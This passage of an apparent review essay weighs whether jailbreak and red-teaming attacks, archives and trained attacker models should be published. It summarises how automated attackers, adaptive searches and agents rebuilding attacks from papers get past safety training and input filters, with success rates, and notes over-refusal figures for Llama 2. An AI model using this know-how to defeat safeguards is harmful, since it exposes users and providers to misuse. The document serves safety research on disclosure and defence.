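Nellessen and Kachman said they would release the code, the trained attacker and a set of 575 tasks after contacting the companies concerned. They publish full conversations only for open-weight targets and withhold the successful attacks on commercial services to prevent people from using them immediately.

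Attacks on open-weight models stay useful longer than attacks on commercial agents, because nobody can patch the copies people already hold. On that basis alone, one would expect researchers to release them less freely. But publishing an attack on a commercial agent could put its customers' email and bank accounts at risk before the company has had time to respond.

The published attacker can write new attacks, which weakens the restriction. The version that succeeded against Gemini had trained only against a model from the open-weight Qwen family, so a person with the weights could try to recreate the withheld attacks. Nellessen and Kachman hoped that developers would use the same material to find and fix weaknesses in their own models.

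### Unreleased generators and company attackers

Samvelyan and colleagues withheld more than most academic groups. When they presented Rainbow Teaming at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2024, they were holding back both the code and the archives while they assessed safety and legal concerns. They described the method as dual-use, meaning that it can serve both helpful and harmful purposes, and wrote that any jailbreak dataset carries a "small but non-negligible" potential for misuse. They also left out the mutator's instructions for rewriting prompts.

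The Rainbow Teaming researchers published an outline of the algorithm, the settings for each experiment, the instructions for the judge and shortened excerpts from one archive. They believed that researchers with enough resources could easily reproduce the work from these. Dang and colleagues later compared RainbowPlus with a version of Rainbow Teaming, though having the original code might have made the comparison fairer.

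Samvelyan and colleagues also argued that Rainbow Teaming would not suit malicious users well, because it needs a lot of computing power and its wide search is a poor fit for a specific purpose, such as writing a false news story about a particular person. This argument applies to the program but much less to an archive. Once the search has finished, a reader can easily copy the prompts and look for one that suits their purpose. By that reasoning, the code would be safer to publish than the archives, but the group treated them alike.

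AI companies also train attackers for their own testing and do not release them. OpenAI, for example, trains one to test its browser agent, a program that reads web pages and acts on them for a user. OpenAI's researchers have described in general terms how they train such attackers, notably in a 2024 paper by Beutel and colleagues. Outsiders can learn from such a paper without getting a program that specialises in defeating a widely used product.

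Companies have other reasons for secrecy. Ganguli and colleagues observed in 2022 that most red-teaming organisations have strong incentives not to share their findings, because the data contain offensive material and may expose embarrassing or sensitive details about a company's system. They expected this problem to get worse as more capable models produced more harmful answers. A company also has less need to publish than a university group, since it can use the attacker to repair its own models without outside help. But if it keeps the attacker private, outsiders cannot check how thorough the testing was, and other developers cannot use the attacker on their models.

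### An audit of hacking agents

Individual cases don't show how common each choice is. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026) counted release decisions for programs in which a language model breaks into computer systems largely by itself. Security testers use such programs with the owner's permission, but criminals could use them without it. The percentages may be different for jailbreak research, where the programs attack language models instead of computers. The release question is similar, however, because in both fields someone can use a published program against a new target.

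Happe and Cito examined 54 papers from 2023 to 2026. They found 35 by searching Scopus, a database of academic publications, and 19 more among papers that cite two influential early studies. Happe scored each paper on eleven points, including whether its researchers discussed misuse and whether they released the code. Two language models then scored the papers separately, and Happe and Cito reviewed every disagreement.

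Happe and Cito found that 21 of the 54 papers (39%) came with public code. Another six (11%) included prompts for the attack without the full code, which they also counted as a release that attackers could use directly. Researchers stated in only four papers (7%) that they had withheld the code or restricted access for security reasons. The other 23 papers (43%) contained no information about release. These omissions are hard to interpret, since researchers may keep code private for commercial reasons or because they never prepared it for others to use.

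The researchers acknowledged the danger of misuse in 31 papers (57%), but reported a concrete step against it in only eight (15%). Concrete steps, as Happe and Cito counted them, were reporting a weakness to the company responsible, restricting access, and giving defenders advice specific to attacks by language models. In four of the eight papers, the only such step was to withhold or restrict the program. In 91% of all the papers, the researchers explained how they had protected their own experiments, for example by running the program on isolated machines.

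Researchers who mentioned possible misuse were more likely to publish their code or prompts than those who didn't. Of the 27 papers with published code or prompts, 19 (70%) mentioned possible misuse, compared with 12 of the other 27 (44%). Publishing a tool may prompt researchers to discuss its dangers, or they may feel that acknowledging the risk is enough. Sixteen of the 27 papers with published code or prompts offered no countermeasure, not even general security advice.

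In nine of the audited papers (17%), the researchers jailbroke a language model so that it would help with the hacking, and none of the nine mentioned telling the model's provider. Three papers mentioned contacting providers, but about dangerous abilities the researchers had observed. Happe and Cito think many researchers see jailbreaks as a routine part of the work and not worth reporting. Their figures cover only what the papers report, so some groups may have taken precautions without reporting them.

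The following table compares the decisions in jailbreak and red-teaming research.

| Work | Date | What is public | What is not | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ganguli and colleagues, crowdworkers' attacks | 2022 | 38,961 attacks, with ratings | Some types of attack that only Anthropic's staff had found | Sharing helps others find and repair failures, and few could afford to collect the data |
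| Zou and colleagues, automated attack | 2023 | The research in full | Nothing announced | Others would find the technique anyway, and similar attacks already circulated |
| Samvelyan and colleagues, Rainbow Teaming | 2024 | Outline of the algorithm, settings, judge's instructions, excerpts | Code, archives and mutator's instructions, as of the 2024 paper | Possible misuse and legal concerns, still under assessment |
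| Jiang and colleagues, WildJailbreak | 2024 | About 262,000 examples, with a planned agreement on use | Under the plan, access without a valid research reason | The benefit to safety research far outweighs the marginal risk |
| Li and colleagues, Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks | 2024 | 2,912 prompts in 537 conversations, with testers' notes | Models' answers and many prompts on biological, chemical and computer security | Low marginal risk for the published part, and export law for sensitive material |
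| Scale AI, J2 | 2025 | Method and selected parts of conversations | Prompts that turn a model into an attacker | Converting a model is easy, so secrecy about the prompts helps prevent misuse |
| Diao and colleagues, AutoRed | 2025 | Method, including the attacker's instructions | 7,162 prompts, except to approved applicants | Malicious users could exploit the prompts |
| Nellessen and Kachman, Slingshot | 2026 | Code, attacker's weights, 575 tasks, conversations with open-weight targets | Successful attacks on commercial services | Publication would allow immediate misuse |
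| *ADVERSA* | 2026 | Code, attacker's weights, logs without the attack prompts | Successful prompts and two of the five goals, except on request | Exact wording could help abusers without a matching benefit to research |

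## What do researchers and defenders gain from open release?

Researchers who favour publishing attacks argue that secrecy mostly hurts defenders. In 2024 the *JailbreakBench* team complained that many studies withheld their prompts or code, so other groups could not repeat the work. The team set up a public store of jailbreaks and expected it to speed up research on defences. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) also defended publishing their methods of breaking defences. They accepted that people could misuse their attack program, but thought it more dangerous to leave developers without capable public tests, because developers would then rely on defences that only appear to work.

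If these researchers are right, released attacks should help people check each other's results, and defences should hold up better after developers train or test them on released material. So far the evidence is stronger for checking results than for better defences.

### Checking and comparing results

Two attack success rates are comparable only if both tests used similar requests, the same settings on the target model, the same number of tries and the same judge. Nguyen and colleagues reversed the ranking of two attacks on Vicuna, a small open-weight model, by changing the number and arrangement of tries. One attack puts the request inside a fictional story, and the other has a model rephrase the request repeatedly. When the rephrasing attack could draw up to 25 answers per request and the story attack only one, the rephrasing attack's success rate was 32 percentage points higher. When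 each attack could draw at most five answers, the story attack's rate was 50 points higher. The researchers had also cut the rephrasing attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

The choice of judge can matter just as much. *JailbreakBench* had three experts label the answers to 200 jailbreak prompts, added 100 harmless examples, and compared six automatic judges with these labels. A judge that only looked for refusal phrases agreed with the labels 56% of the time. It caught 91% of the real successes but also counted 64% of the failures as successes. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, agreed 72% of the time. It counted only 9% of the failures as successes but missed 61% of the real ones. If half of an attack's answers were truly harmful, these error rates would lead the phrase judge to report a success rate of about 78% and Llama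 Guard about 24%.

The team chose Llama 3 70B, which agreed with the labels 90.7% of the time, as its standard judge. GPT-4 did almost as well, but it is expensive to query and OpenAI can change it, whereas anyone can keep running the same copy of an open-weight judge. The team also turned off random sampling in the target models.

Anyone who submits an attack to the *JailbreakBench* ranking must include the artifacts so that other groups can rerun or rescore it. Stored answers matter most for models that a company hosts, because the company may have changed the model since the test and the same prompts may no longer produce the same answers. A permanent archive also protects research from losing its sources. For example, several studies used material from Jailbreak Chat, a prompt-sharing website that has gone offline.

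When a study publishes its material, outsiders can check its findings. A large comparison of 17 jailbreaks reported that requests about political activities succeeded more than 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, although OpenAI prohibited such uses. Because the requests were public, Chouldechova and colleagues could read the ten in that category. They judged that only one clearly broke OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed.

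Chouldechova and colleagues tried the 160 requests from the same study without a jailbreak, about 50 times each, and had a success rate of 83%. The study's best jailbreak had a success rate of 88% on the same model with about as many tries. The two tests used different judges, so the comparison is rough, but the jailbreak seems to have added little.

Neither of these checks needed a working jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues used the plain requests and a description of the experiment, which are among the least dangerous things a study can publish. They also found that many papers define their success rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of the published code. So the case for releasing material openly is strongest for requests, settings, scoring code and logs. Outsiders still need the jailbreak prompts to repeat an attack or try it on another model.

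### Training to the test

Maple and colleagues object that a model trained against a published test can score well without becoming safer. This objection applies to public judges as well as public prompts. A model can learn to refuse the prompts in a test, or anything that resembles them. A developer can also build the test's judge into its product and block every answer the judge would flag. The product would then get a perfect score, even if the judge was often wrong.

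*JailbreakBench* guards against part of this problem by not allowing submissions to use its judge. It also includes 100 harmless requests on the same topics as its harmful ones, to catch models that refuse everything, and flags any defence or model that refuses more than 90% of them. Llama 2 refused more than 60% of these harmless requests without any added defence, so a model could become much less useful before the benchmark flagged it.

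Maple and colleagues support their objection with *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a scoring system called BenchRisk. BenchRisk covers 57 ways a benchmark can mislead its users and 196 possible precautions. Each failure has a severity between 0 and 1 and starts with a likelihood of 1. The benchmark earns points for the risk it removes. For example, letting developers run a test as often as they like has a severity of 0.8. If restricting access lowers the likelihood from 1 to 0.3, the benchmark earns 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.56 points.

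McGregor and colleagues scored 26 benchmarks, not including *JailbreakBench*, on a scale from 0 to 100. On longevity, or how well a benchmark keeps its value over time, 20 scored 11 or less. Ganguli and colleagues' public collection of attacks scored 5. The private version of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, scored 52, compared with 9 for the public version. MLCommons's general safety benchmark, AILuminate, scored highest, at 75.

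BenchRisk's longevity scores are expert estimates of risk, and nobody measured how long the benchmarks lasted. Many of the precautions that earn longevity points involve keeping material private, so public benchmarks score low almost by definition. Several people worked on both BenchRisk and the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark. McGregor and colleagues looked at how quickly models improved on seven benchmarks and found the slowest progress on private ARC-AGI, but they considered the sample far too small for conclusions. They also acknowledged that downloadable benchmarks may advance the field faster, and did not recommend keeping every benchmark private.

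Benchmark maintainers can limit the problem without giving up public tests. AILuminate has more than 24,000 prompts per language, split between a public practice set and a private official one. Developers can practise openly, and a much better score on the practice set than on the official one would be a warning sign. *Jailbreak Distillation* (2025) proposes a benchmark that its maintainers can regenerate. They start from a list of harmful goals, use existing attacks to turn each goal into many prompts, and use a small group of models to help choose among the results. A developer that has trained on one edition then faces new prompts in the next. But if every edition uses the same attacks, a model may learn to recognise their style, so the maintainers would also need new attack methods from time to time.

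### Training models on attack archives

*JailbreakBench* encourages developers to train on its prompts, which is the practice Maple and colleagues warn about. Whether such training is a defence or cheating on the test depends on how well the trained model resists attacks it has not seen.

Samvelyan and colleagues tested this with Rainbow Teaming. They produced 15 archives of 100 prompts each against Llama 2-chat 7B, using 12 for training and the other three for testing. A larger Llama model wrote a safe refusal for each training prompt, and the team trained the 7B model on these refusals. They then ran Rainbow Teaming again from the start against the trained model.

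| Test of Llama 2-chat 7B | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Success of the 300 held-out prompts, judged by GPT-4 | 92% | 0.3% |
| Success of the same prompts, judged by Llama Guard | 95% | 0.7% |
| Success of PAIR, a different attack program, on *JailbreakBench* requests | 14% | 0% |
| Success of the prompts from a new Rainbow Teaming run, judged by GPT-4 | 92% | 39% |
| Score on a school mathematics test | 22.4% | 21.9% |
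| Score on a general knowledge test | 41.2% | 40.5% |

The training made the model much harder to attack and reduced its general ability only slightly. The 0.3% success rate is one success in 300 held-out prompts, but those prompts came from the same program as the training prompts, with the same categories and target, so the low rate means that the model had learned to refuse this family of prompts. PAIR works differently, so its drop to zero is better evidence of general resistance, though it had succeeded only 14% of the time before the training.

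In the new run, the program could respond to the trained model's refusals and keep whatever still worked. Even without finding a new type of attack, it would have benefited from making many attempts. With at least 16 prompts in each of 2,000 rounds, and about a quarter discarded as too similar to their parents, each of the 100 cells received roughly 240 attempts. If each attempt succeeded independently 0.3% of the time, the chance of at least one success in a cell would be 1 − 0.997<sup>240</sup>, or about 51%.

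This calculation is crude because the attempts are not independent and the held-out prompts were selected over others for an archive, so an ordinary attempt probably works less often. Still, it explains how a model can refuse almost every prompt on a list while a search program finds a weakness in 39% of the categories. Someone who copies prompts from an old archive would rarely succeed against the trained model, but someone who can run the generator would still find prompts that work.

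The gap also matters for what defenders need, because a developer with only the archive could have removed most of the known weakness, measured 0.3%, and might have stopped there. Finding the 39% required the generator. Samvelyan and colleagues expected that several rounds of attack and training would strengthen the model further, but they tried only one. Other groups could not easily continue the experiment because the team was withholding both the code and the archives.

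The effect of public archives on the models people actually use is harder to judge. Meta trained Llama 2-chat partly on Anthropic's public harmlessness data, which Samvelyan and colleagues credit to Ganguli and colleagues' red-teaming project. An open-weight model therefore benefited from published material of this kind, but there is no version trained without it for comparison, and 92% of Rainbow Teaming's prompts still succeeded against the model. After training on Rainbow Teaming's prompts, the model's average safety score on Anthropic's data rose from 0.883 to 0.897, while its helpfulness score slipped from 0.518 to 0.513.

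### Testing defences against an attacker that adapts

Nasr and colleagues examined 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. Some add instructions to the prompt, and others train the model on examples of attacks, filter its inputs and outputs, or rely on a check that the attacker cannot see. Researchers now commonly test such defences with fixed lists of old prompts or with general attack programs not adjusted to the defence.

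The group instead used attackers that try a prompt and use the result to adjust the next one. One method uses the target model's internal calculations, another trains a language model by reinforcement learning, and a third uses a language model to keep altering the most promising prompts. The group also held a public competition with more than 500 participants. For each defence, it chose the method it thought most likely to succeed and gave it plenty of computing power. It checked successful attacks by hand because an attacker can also fool an automatic judge.

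Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Two defences that add instructions to the prompt had held the success rate to as little as 1% on a fixed test, and the search program raised it to more than 95%. The rate against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist instructions hidden in the data it reads, rose from 2% to 96%. Circuit Breakers, a method of training models against jailbreaks, failed on every request in the HarmBench test. In a subset of cases used to compare people with the search program, the program succeeded in 69% of cases, while the competition's participants together succeeded in all of them.

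Filters did only slightly better. Three of those in the study, Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and PIGuard, are small classifiers trained on harmless prompts mixed with known attacks. The search program got past the first two more than 90% of the time and past PIGuard 71% of the time. It had access to each filter's confidence score, which a real attacker might not have. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters worth having, because filters stop unsophisticated or opportunistic attackers. Most people who paste prompts from a public archive are in that group, so a filter trained on the archive may offset some of the harm from releasing it.

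A filter that relies too closely on a fixed list can fail when an attacker simply rewords a prompt. Maiorano (2026), in *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, built a filter from eight fixed text patterns, and it stopped every jailbreak in a small set of test prompts. When a language model rephrased a larger set, the share it blocked fell by 15 percentage points for jailbreaks and by 25 points for attempts to extract a system's hidden instructions. The targets were simple imitations of chatbots, so the figures illustrate the weakness of fixed lists but do not measure how well such filters work in real products.

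Nasr and colleagues deliberately favoured the attacker because they wanted to know whether anyone could break each defence. They did not study how hard it would be for an ordinary user with limited time and money. The defences also faced different tests, so the attack success rates cannot be used to rank them. The group measured the effect of the attacker's knowledge for one defence, MELON, which depends partly on a hidden prompt. The search program succeeded 76% of the time without knowing how MELON worked and 95% with full knowledge of it. Publishing how a defence works can therefore help attackers too, although security researchers generally assume that attackers will eventually learn the design.

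A list of old prompts can prove that a defence fails, but passing the list is weak evidence that a defence works. *JailbreakBench* tested several defences with stored prompts that had worked on the undefended models. One defence, which replaces a few words with synonyms, kept every attack's success rate to 24% or less. Nobody had adapted the prompts to the defence, so *JailbreakBench* treats such figures as a minimum for what a determined attacker could achieve.

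Defenders may need a working attacker during training as well as afterwards. Nasr and colleagues point to earlier research on image recognition, where models trained on a fixed set of attacks failed against new ones, and only generating fresh attacks throughout training produced meaningful resistance. If language models behave the same way, an automated attacker would be more useful to a developer than an archive of attacks. Nasr and colleagues also warn against designing defences just to withstand their own attacks, since a defence that does so has met only a minimum requirement and might still fail against a different attacker.

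A defender can also build an attacker or hire people to do the testing, so none of this settles whether the attackers should be public. Nasr and colleagues used existing ideas and published their findings and methods so that others could do the same. A defender's gain from a ready-made attacker therefore depends on what they could build alone.

### Which defenders depend on public artifacts

Large AI companies depend least on open releases, because they have their own attackers and specialist testers. Nasr and colleagues included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. But large companies also use public tests. Two months after *JailbreakBench* was first released, its team counted the developers of Google's Gemini 1.5 among its users. Even a company with a better attacker can use a common test to compare its results with other companies' results, and outsiders can use it to check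 the company's claims.

The team's list of early users is one of the few direct records of who uses such material. It includes two papers that used the stored jailbreaks, one that used the judge's instructions, and six that used the collection of harmful and harmless requests, which poses the least risk. The list covers only two months of research papers, so it would miss a small company that trained a product on the jailbreaks without writing about it.

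University groups can save a lot of computing by reusing stored prompts. In the *JailbreakBench* tests, the program that Zou and colleagues released in 2023 queried the target about 256,000 times for each request, while replaying one of its stored results takes a single query. The benchmark's testing tools can also run entirely on cloud services, so a group does not need its own specialised processors. Many small teams could not afford to run a generator such as Rainbow Teaming repeatedly, even if its code were public. Teams with the smallest budgets would therefore get the most use out of an archive, although it offers weaker protection than a generator would. A trained attacker's weights could be a compromise, because users would not have to train the model themselves.

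Builders of small open-weight models may need the help most. In the test by Maple and colleagues, the share of safe answers under attack fell by about 21 percentage points on average for the three models with 31 billion parameters or fewer. The average for the five larger models must have stayed about the same. Maple and colleagues call this difference preliminary because they tested so few models. Because nobody can patch downloaded copies, the builder has to find weaknesses before release, without reports from outside attackers.

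There is little proof that small developers have gained much so far. The clearest improvement came from Samvelyan and colleagues, mostly Meta researchers, who trained on archives they had not published. Their experiment is good evidence that attack data can strengthen a model, but weaker evidence that small developers would use such data if it were published. They would also need safe answers to train on, computing time and a way to check whether the model had lost abilities.

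Restricted access would help some defenders more than others. The MLCommons policy of showing attack material only to authorised reviewers lets an auditor check a published score, but a small developer looking for training data would need a different arrangement.

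## How much does a release add to what a malicious user can already do?

Marginal uplift is what a release adds to what a malicious user can already do. If someone has a 30% chance of getting a forbidden answer with existing tools, and a 50% chance after a research group publishes its attack, the uplift for that person is 20 percentage points. Someone whose chance was already 50% gains nothing, unless the publication saves time, money or effort. An attack's success rate is therefore a poor measure of the danger of publishing it unless we also know what its users would have done without it.

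### Who gains from a publication

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out when publishing AI research helps attackers more than defenders. It responds to a dispute over GPT-2, a text generator whose largest versions OpenAI held back in 2019 for fear of misuse. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt and published a version to show that a malicious group could easily do the same. Other critics borrowed arguments from computer security, where researchers usually publish a software flaw after warning the maker. Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that those arguments applied to AI.

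Their first factor is counterfactual possession, which is whether attackers would have got the knowledge without the publication, by discovering it themselves or hearing of it from other attackers. They also ask whether attackers would read and understand the research, and how much else they would need to use it. They ask the same questions about defenders, and also how much effort publication would attract, whether a good solution exists, and how hard that solution would be to spread. The table applies these factors to jailbreaks.

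| Factor | Question | For a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers' counterfactual possession | Would attackers have the knowledge anyway? | Often, if the trick already circulates; less often for a trained attacker's weights |
| Attackers' ability to apply it | Can attackers use what they read? | Anyone can paste a prompt, but few can run a generator |
| Defenders' counterfactual possession | Would defenders have found it anyway? | Large companies often would; small developers less often |
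| Effort on solutions | How many more people will work on a defence? | More groups, if they can run the attack themselves |
| Availability of a solution | Does an effective repair exist? | Blocking one prompt is easy, but removing the underlying weakness is not |
| Spread of the solution | Can the repair reach everyone? | A company can update a served model at once, but nobody can patch downloaded copies |

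A patch usually removes a software flaw completely and reaches users quickly. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws would. Their main reason was that AI misuse often exploits social habits that a patch can't fix, such as trusting a familiar voice on the phone. Jailbreaks of served models are closer to software flaws because the weakness is in a product that its owner controls, though the owner can usually fix only part of it.

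Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the common defence that another group will soon publish the same result, or that a publication adds little to the existing literature. They want researchers to ask instead what decision they would like the whole field to adopt. Li and colleagues relied partly on this defence when they justified releasing their human jailbreaks by pointing to the many similar collections already available. Even if each release adds little, all the releases together can add a great deal.

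The people who gain most from a release are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", with enough skill to apply the published knowledge but not enough to discover it. Releasing code also helps people who lack the skill to work from a description of the method, and releasing model weights helps people who cannot afford to train a model themselves.

The added risk depends on the type of release, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 1,000 people want to misuse a chatbot: 900 can only paste prompts, 90 can run a program, and 10 can devise their own attacks. If publishing working prompts raises the first group's chance of success from 5% to 45%, it produces 360 extra successes. If publishing code raises the second group's chance from 20% to 50%, it produces 27 extra successes. The ten experts gain little from either. Code would be the more dangerous release only if each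 person able to run it could do more than 13 times as much harm as a person who pastes prompts.

### Rebuilding attacks from published papers

Withholding code protects people only if the code is hard to rebuild. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI agents can rebuild it. One language model reads a jailbreak paper and writes a plan, another turns the plan into a program, and a third checks the program against the plan. The agents rebuilt 30 attacks in an average of 28.2 minutes each, and finished 82% of their runs within an hour. They had only the paper for eight of the attacks, but for the other 22 they could also read usable code that the original researchers had published.

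Fang and colleagues then ran each rebuilt attack against the model used in its original paper, with the same settings where possible. On average, the rebuilt attacks succeeded 0.26 percentage points more often than the papers had reported. That average is close to zero partly because large errors cancelled out. Individual attacks ranged from 16 points below the reported rate to 20 points above it, and the typical difference in either direction was 5.7 points. The agents also got an extra round of repair when an attack fell more than 10 points short, but not when it overshot. This round cut the average shortfall of six attacks from 16.2 to 7.6 points, which raised the overall average by nearly 2 points.

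The eight attacks without public code are the best evidence on the effect of withholding code. By the rates that Fang and colleagues list, the agent's versions of these attacks had success rates about 4.5 percentage points below the originals on average, while its versions of the other 22 were about 2 points above. The eight still succeeded between 75% and 96% of the time against GPT-4 or GPT-4o. For attacks like these, keeping the code private means that an attacker needs about half an hour of an agent's time to reproduce the attack and gets a success rate a few percentage points lower.

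Other kinds of attack may be harder to rebuild. All 30 attacks in the test work by rewording or disguising a request, and none needs access to the target's parameters. The agents copied prompt templates word for word from the papers, so they would have had more trouble with a paper that left its templates out, as Samvelyan and colleagues did with their mutator's instructions. The experiment also did not test rebuilding a trained attacker, which takes computing power as well as a program.

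The agents ran on commercial models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, so anyone whose account the providers did not block could do the same work. Fang and colleagues acknowledged that their system might make misuse easier by reducing the engineering it requires, and they published its code.

### What the original code still adds

Fang and colleagues also rebuilt five attacks twice, once from the paper alone and once with the original researchers' code. The average success rate was 66.5% without the code and 86.3% with it, compared with 77.0% in the original papers. The code mostly supplied small details that the papers had left out, such as default settings and the exact format of the answer.

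Having the code added about 5 points for an attack that consists mainly of a template, and 48.6 points for one that runs a long conversation and needed the largest program. The average gain across the five attacks was about 20 points, which may be too high for a typical attack because Fang and colleagues chose mostly recent methods and those that had beaten their reported rates by the widest margins.

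A user without the code can make up for a lower success rate by trying again. If the tries were independent, two tries with the version built from text would succeed with probability

1 − (1 − 0.665)<sup>2</sup> = 0.888

or 88.8%, which is slightly more than one try with the original code. By this reckoning, withholding the code costs the attacker one extra attempt.

But the calculation treats five different attacks as one average attack. The listed gains imply that two of the text-only versions succeeded more than 80% of the time and three only slightly more than 50%. Averaged across the five attacks, at least one of two independent tries would succeed about 86% of the time, which is no better than a single try with the code.

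The tries are also unlikely to be independent. If an agent has misread the paper, its program repeats the same mistake every time it runs. Some requests are much harder than others. Suppose 70% of the requests succeed on 95% of tries and the other 30% never succeed. The average success rate is 66.5%, as in the experiment, but a second try raises it only to 69.8%. The real gain from a second try is probably somewhere between this and what independent tries would give. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which the success rate grew with the number of tries according to a power law, which is slower than independent tries would predict. A user would probably gain more by switching to a different published attack than by repeating the same one.

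The result is also limited because nearly all the attacks were scored against GPT-4 or GPT-4o, older models that are vulnerable to many kinds of jailbreak, so a program with small mistakes can still do well. On a more resistant model, the same mistakes might decide whether an attack works at all, which would make the original code more useful. If the original attack also fails there, its code is no use either. When Fang and colleagues ran the 30 attacks on ten models, some newer ones resisted most of them.

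### General models as substitutes for released attackers

A malicious user without a specialised attacker can ask an ordinary language model to write jailbreaks. Panfilov and colleagues measured how well this works for more than 600 pairs of attacker and target. They briefly trained 22 open-weight models to stop refusing, then had them attack 29 targets, including commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each attacker used published methods, among them PAIR and TAP, which revise a prompt based on the target's answers. An attack counted as a success if any of up to 25 tries produced the harmful answer, and the researchers kept the best method for each pair.

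More capable models were better attackers. The researchers measured capability by score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. They report a rank correlation between this score and average attack success of more than 0.84 in their main results and more than 0.88 in their introduction, where 1 is a perfect match. A strong judge helped pick out the best prompt, but when the attacker could use all 25 tries, the success rate was about the same with a weak judge.

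The gap between attacker and target predicted success better than the attacker's ability alone. If *a* and *t* are the two models' exam scores, written as fractions, Panfilov and colleagues define the gap as

*δ* = ln(*a* / (1 − *a*)) − ln(*t* / (1 − *t*))

and their typical fitted line for the success rate *S* is

ln(*S* / (1 − *S*)) = 1.73 *δ* − 0.79

The strongest attacker in the study scored about 0.62. The formula predicts that it would succeed about 5% of the time against a target that scored 0.85. If somebody then released an open-weight model that also scored 0.85, attackers who used it would have a predicted success rate of about 31%. The 31% is an extrapolation beyond the attackers that the researchers tested, and the formula fits some targets badly, including four early Llama models that were much harder to break than their scores suggested. Still, the example shows how a general-purpose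 model could help attackers a lot even though nobody released it as an attack tool.

Publishing a specialised attacker adds whatever it can achieve beyond a general model of the same generation. Panfilov and colleagues warn that their formula would miss a weak model that training had turned into a strong attacker. One example is Slingshot, a small attacker that Nellessen and Kachman trained against AI agents. It often succeeded against the model it trained on and against Gemini 2.5 Flash, but almost never against GPT-5 Nano. Panfilov and colleagues also note that attackers trained for one target often do poorly against newer ones. So a released attacker may add a lot against targets similar to the one it trained on, and little against others.

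Recent commercial models are harder targets, but the same public tools still work on them some of the time. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) attacked three Anthropic models using uncensored open-weight models, which have been modified to no longer refuse requests. The attack software is open-source, and the attacker models, with 27 and 32 billion parameters, ran on local machines. Franco tried 7,826 harmful requests and counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five judge models rated the answer harmful.

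| Published method | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP, which searches a tree of revised prompts | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| PAP, which rewrites a request once to be more persuasive | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Fixed templates and encodings | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |

A general attacker and a public method can therefore break these models on 5% to 9% of requests. A new attacker has to exceed that rate before its release adds much. The low rate for fixed templates suggests that copying a well-known trick adds almost nothing against such models, although these templates were general disguises, not prompts already selected because they worked on the target. Franco accessed the models through an API, without the extra filters and monitoring that a finished product may have. The attacker model also changed between the tests of Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, so the difference between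 their results is uncertain.

Franco also found that persistence helped less than it would have if each step had the same small chance of success. TAP's three steps would then have contributed about equally, but against Fable 5.1 the first step produced 364 of the 670 successes. The models kept refusing most of the requests they had refused at the first step.

A malicious user can also skip the jailbreak and ask an uncensored open-weight model for the forbidden content directly. Jailbreaking a commercial model then helps that user only to the extent that its answers are better. The difference in quality matters for tasks near the limit of what the best models can do, but hardly at all for an insulting message or a simple scam.

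### Published methods as material for automated search

Published attacks can also help AI agents develop better ones. In *Claudini* (2026), researchers gave coding agents a library of 33 published attack methods, with working code and past results, and asked them to invent improvements. The agents wrote new attack programs rather than jailbreaks, ran them with a fixed amount of computing power, studied the scores and tried again. Like Zou and colleagues' attack, the programs use a model's internal calculations to search for a string of text that makes the model produce a chosen reply.

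The new programs beat every method in the library. The team first had the agent, Claude Opus 4.6, attack GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight model that OpenAI built to screen messages for other systems. On 40 requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons that the agent had not seen, the best published method got past the filter 47.5% of the time. The best programs from two separate runs got past it 75% and 80% of the time.

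In another experiment, the agent improved its programs by trying to make three unrelated small models produce random strings. The team then used the best program for prompt injection against Meta-SecAlign-70B, which Meta had trained to resist such attacks. The program succeeded every time, compared with 82% for the best published method after automatic tuning, even though the agent had never worked on this model or task.

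Most of the improvement came from combining parts of existing methods and adjusting their settings. The agents rarely had new ideas, and the team saw no fundamentally new algorithm. Because the agents relied on existing methods, the team also tested them without the library. Two agents started again with only Zou and colleagues' method. They could use the internet but were not told to look for other methods. The score in the table measures how far the model is from producing the chosen text, so lower is better and zero is perfect.

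| Agent | Best score with all 33 methods | Best score with one method and the internet |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.12 | 2.12 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.06 | 6.03 |

Without the library, both agents did worse than ordinary automatic tuning of the published methods, which reached 1.70. Claude found one other published method online and used it, while GPT-5.5 mostly kept adjusting the settings of the method it had. The test covered two agents and one small target, and an agent told to search the literature would probably have done better. Still, the result suggests that a collection of working code is much more useful to an agent than the same knowledge scattered across papers. An agent system like the one in Jailbreak Foundry could assemble such a collection, though Fang and colleagues have not yet applied theirs to attacks that need a model's internals.

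The *Claudini* team published all the new attacks and the code for testing them. They saw limited potential for serious misuse because the attacks were not much stronger than existing ones and work only with full access to the target. They also argued that the weaknesses exist whether or not anyone publishes them, and that secrecy helps only the attackers who would find them anyway.

The experiment without the library weakens this last argument, because agents that lacked other researchers' published methods found worse attacks. Each of the 33 methods may have added little when it appeared, but together they let an agent produce attacks better than any of them. Shevlane and Dafoe had this effect in mind when they asked researchers to judge a policy for the whole field.

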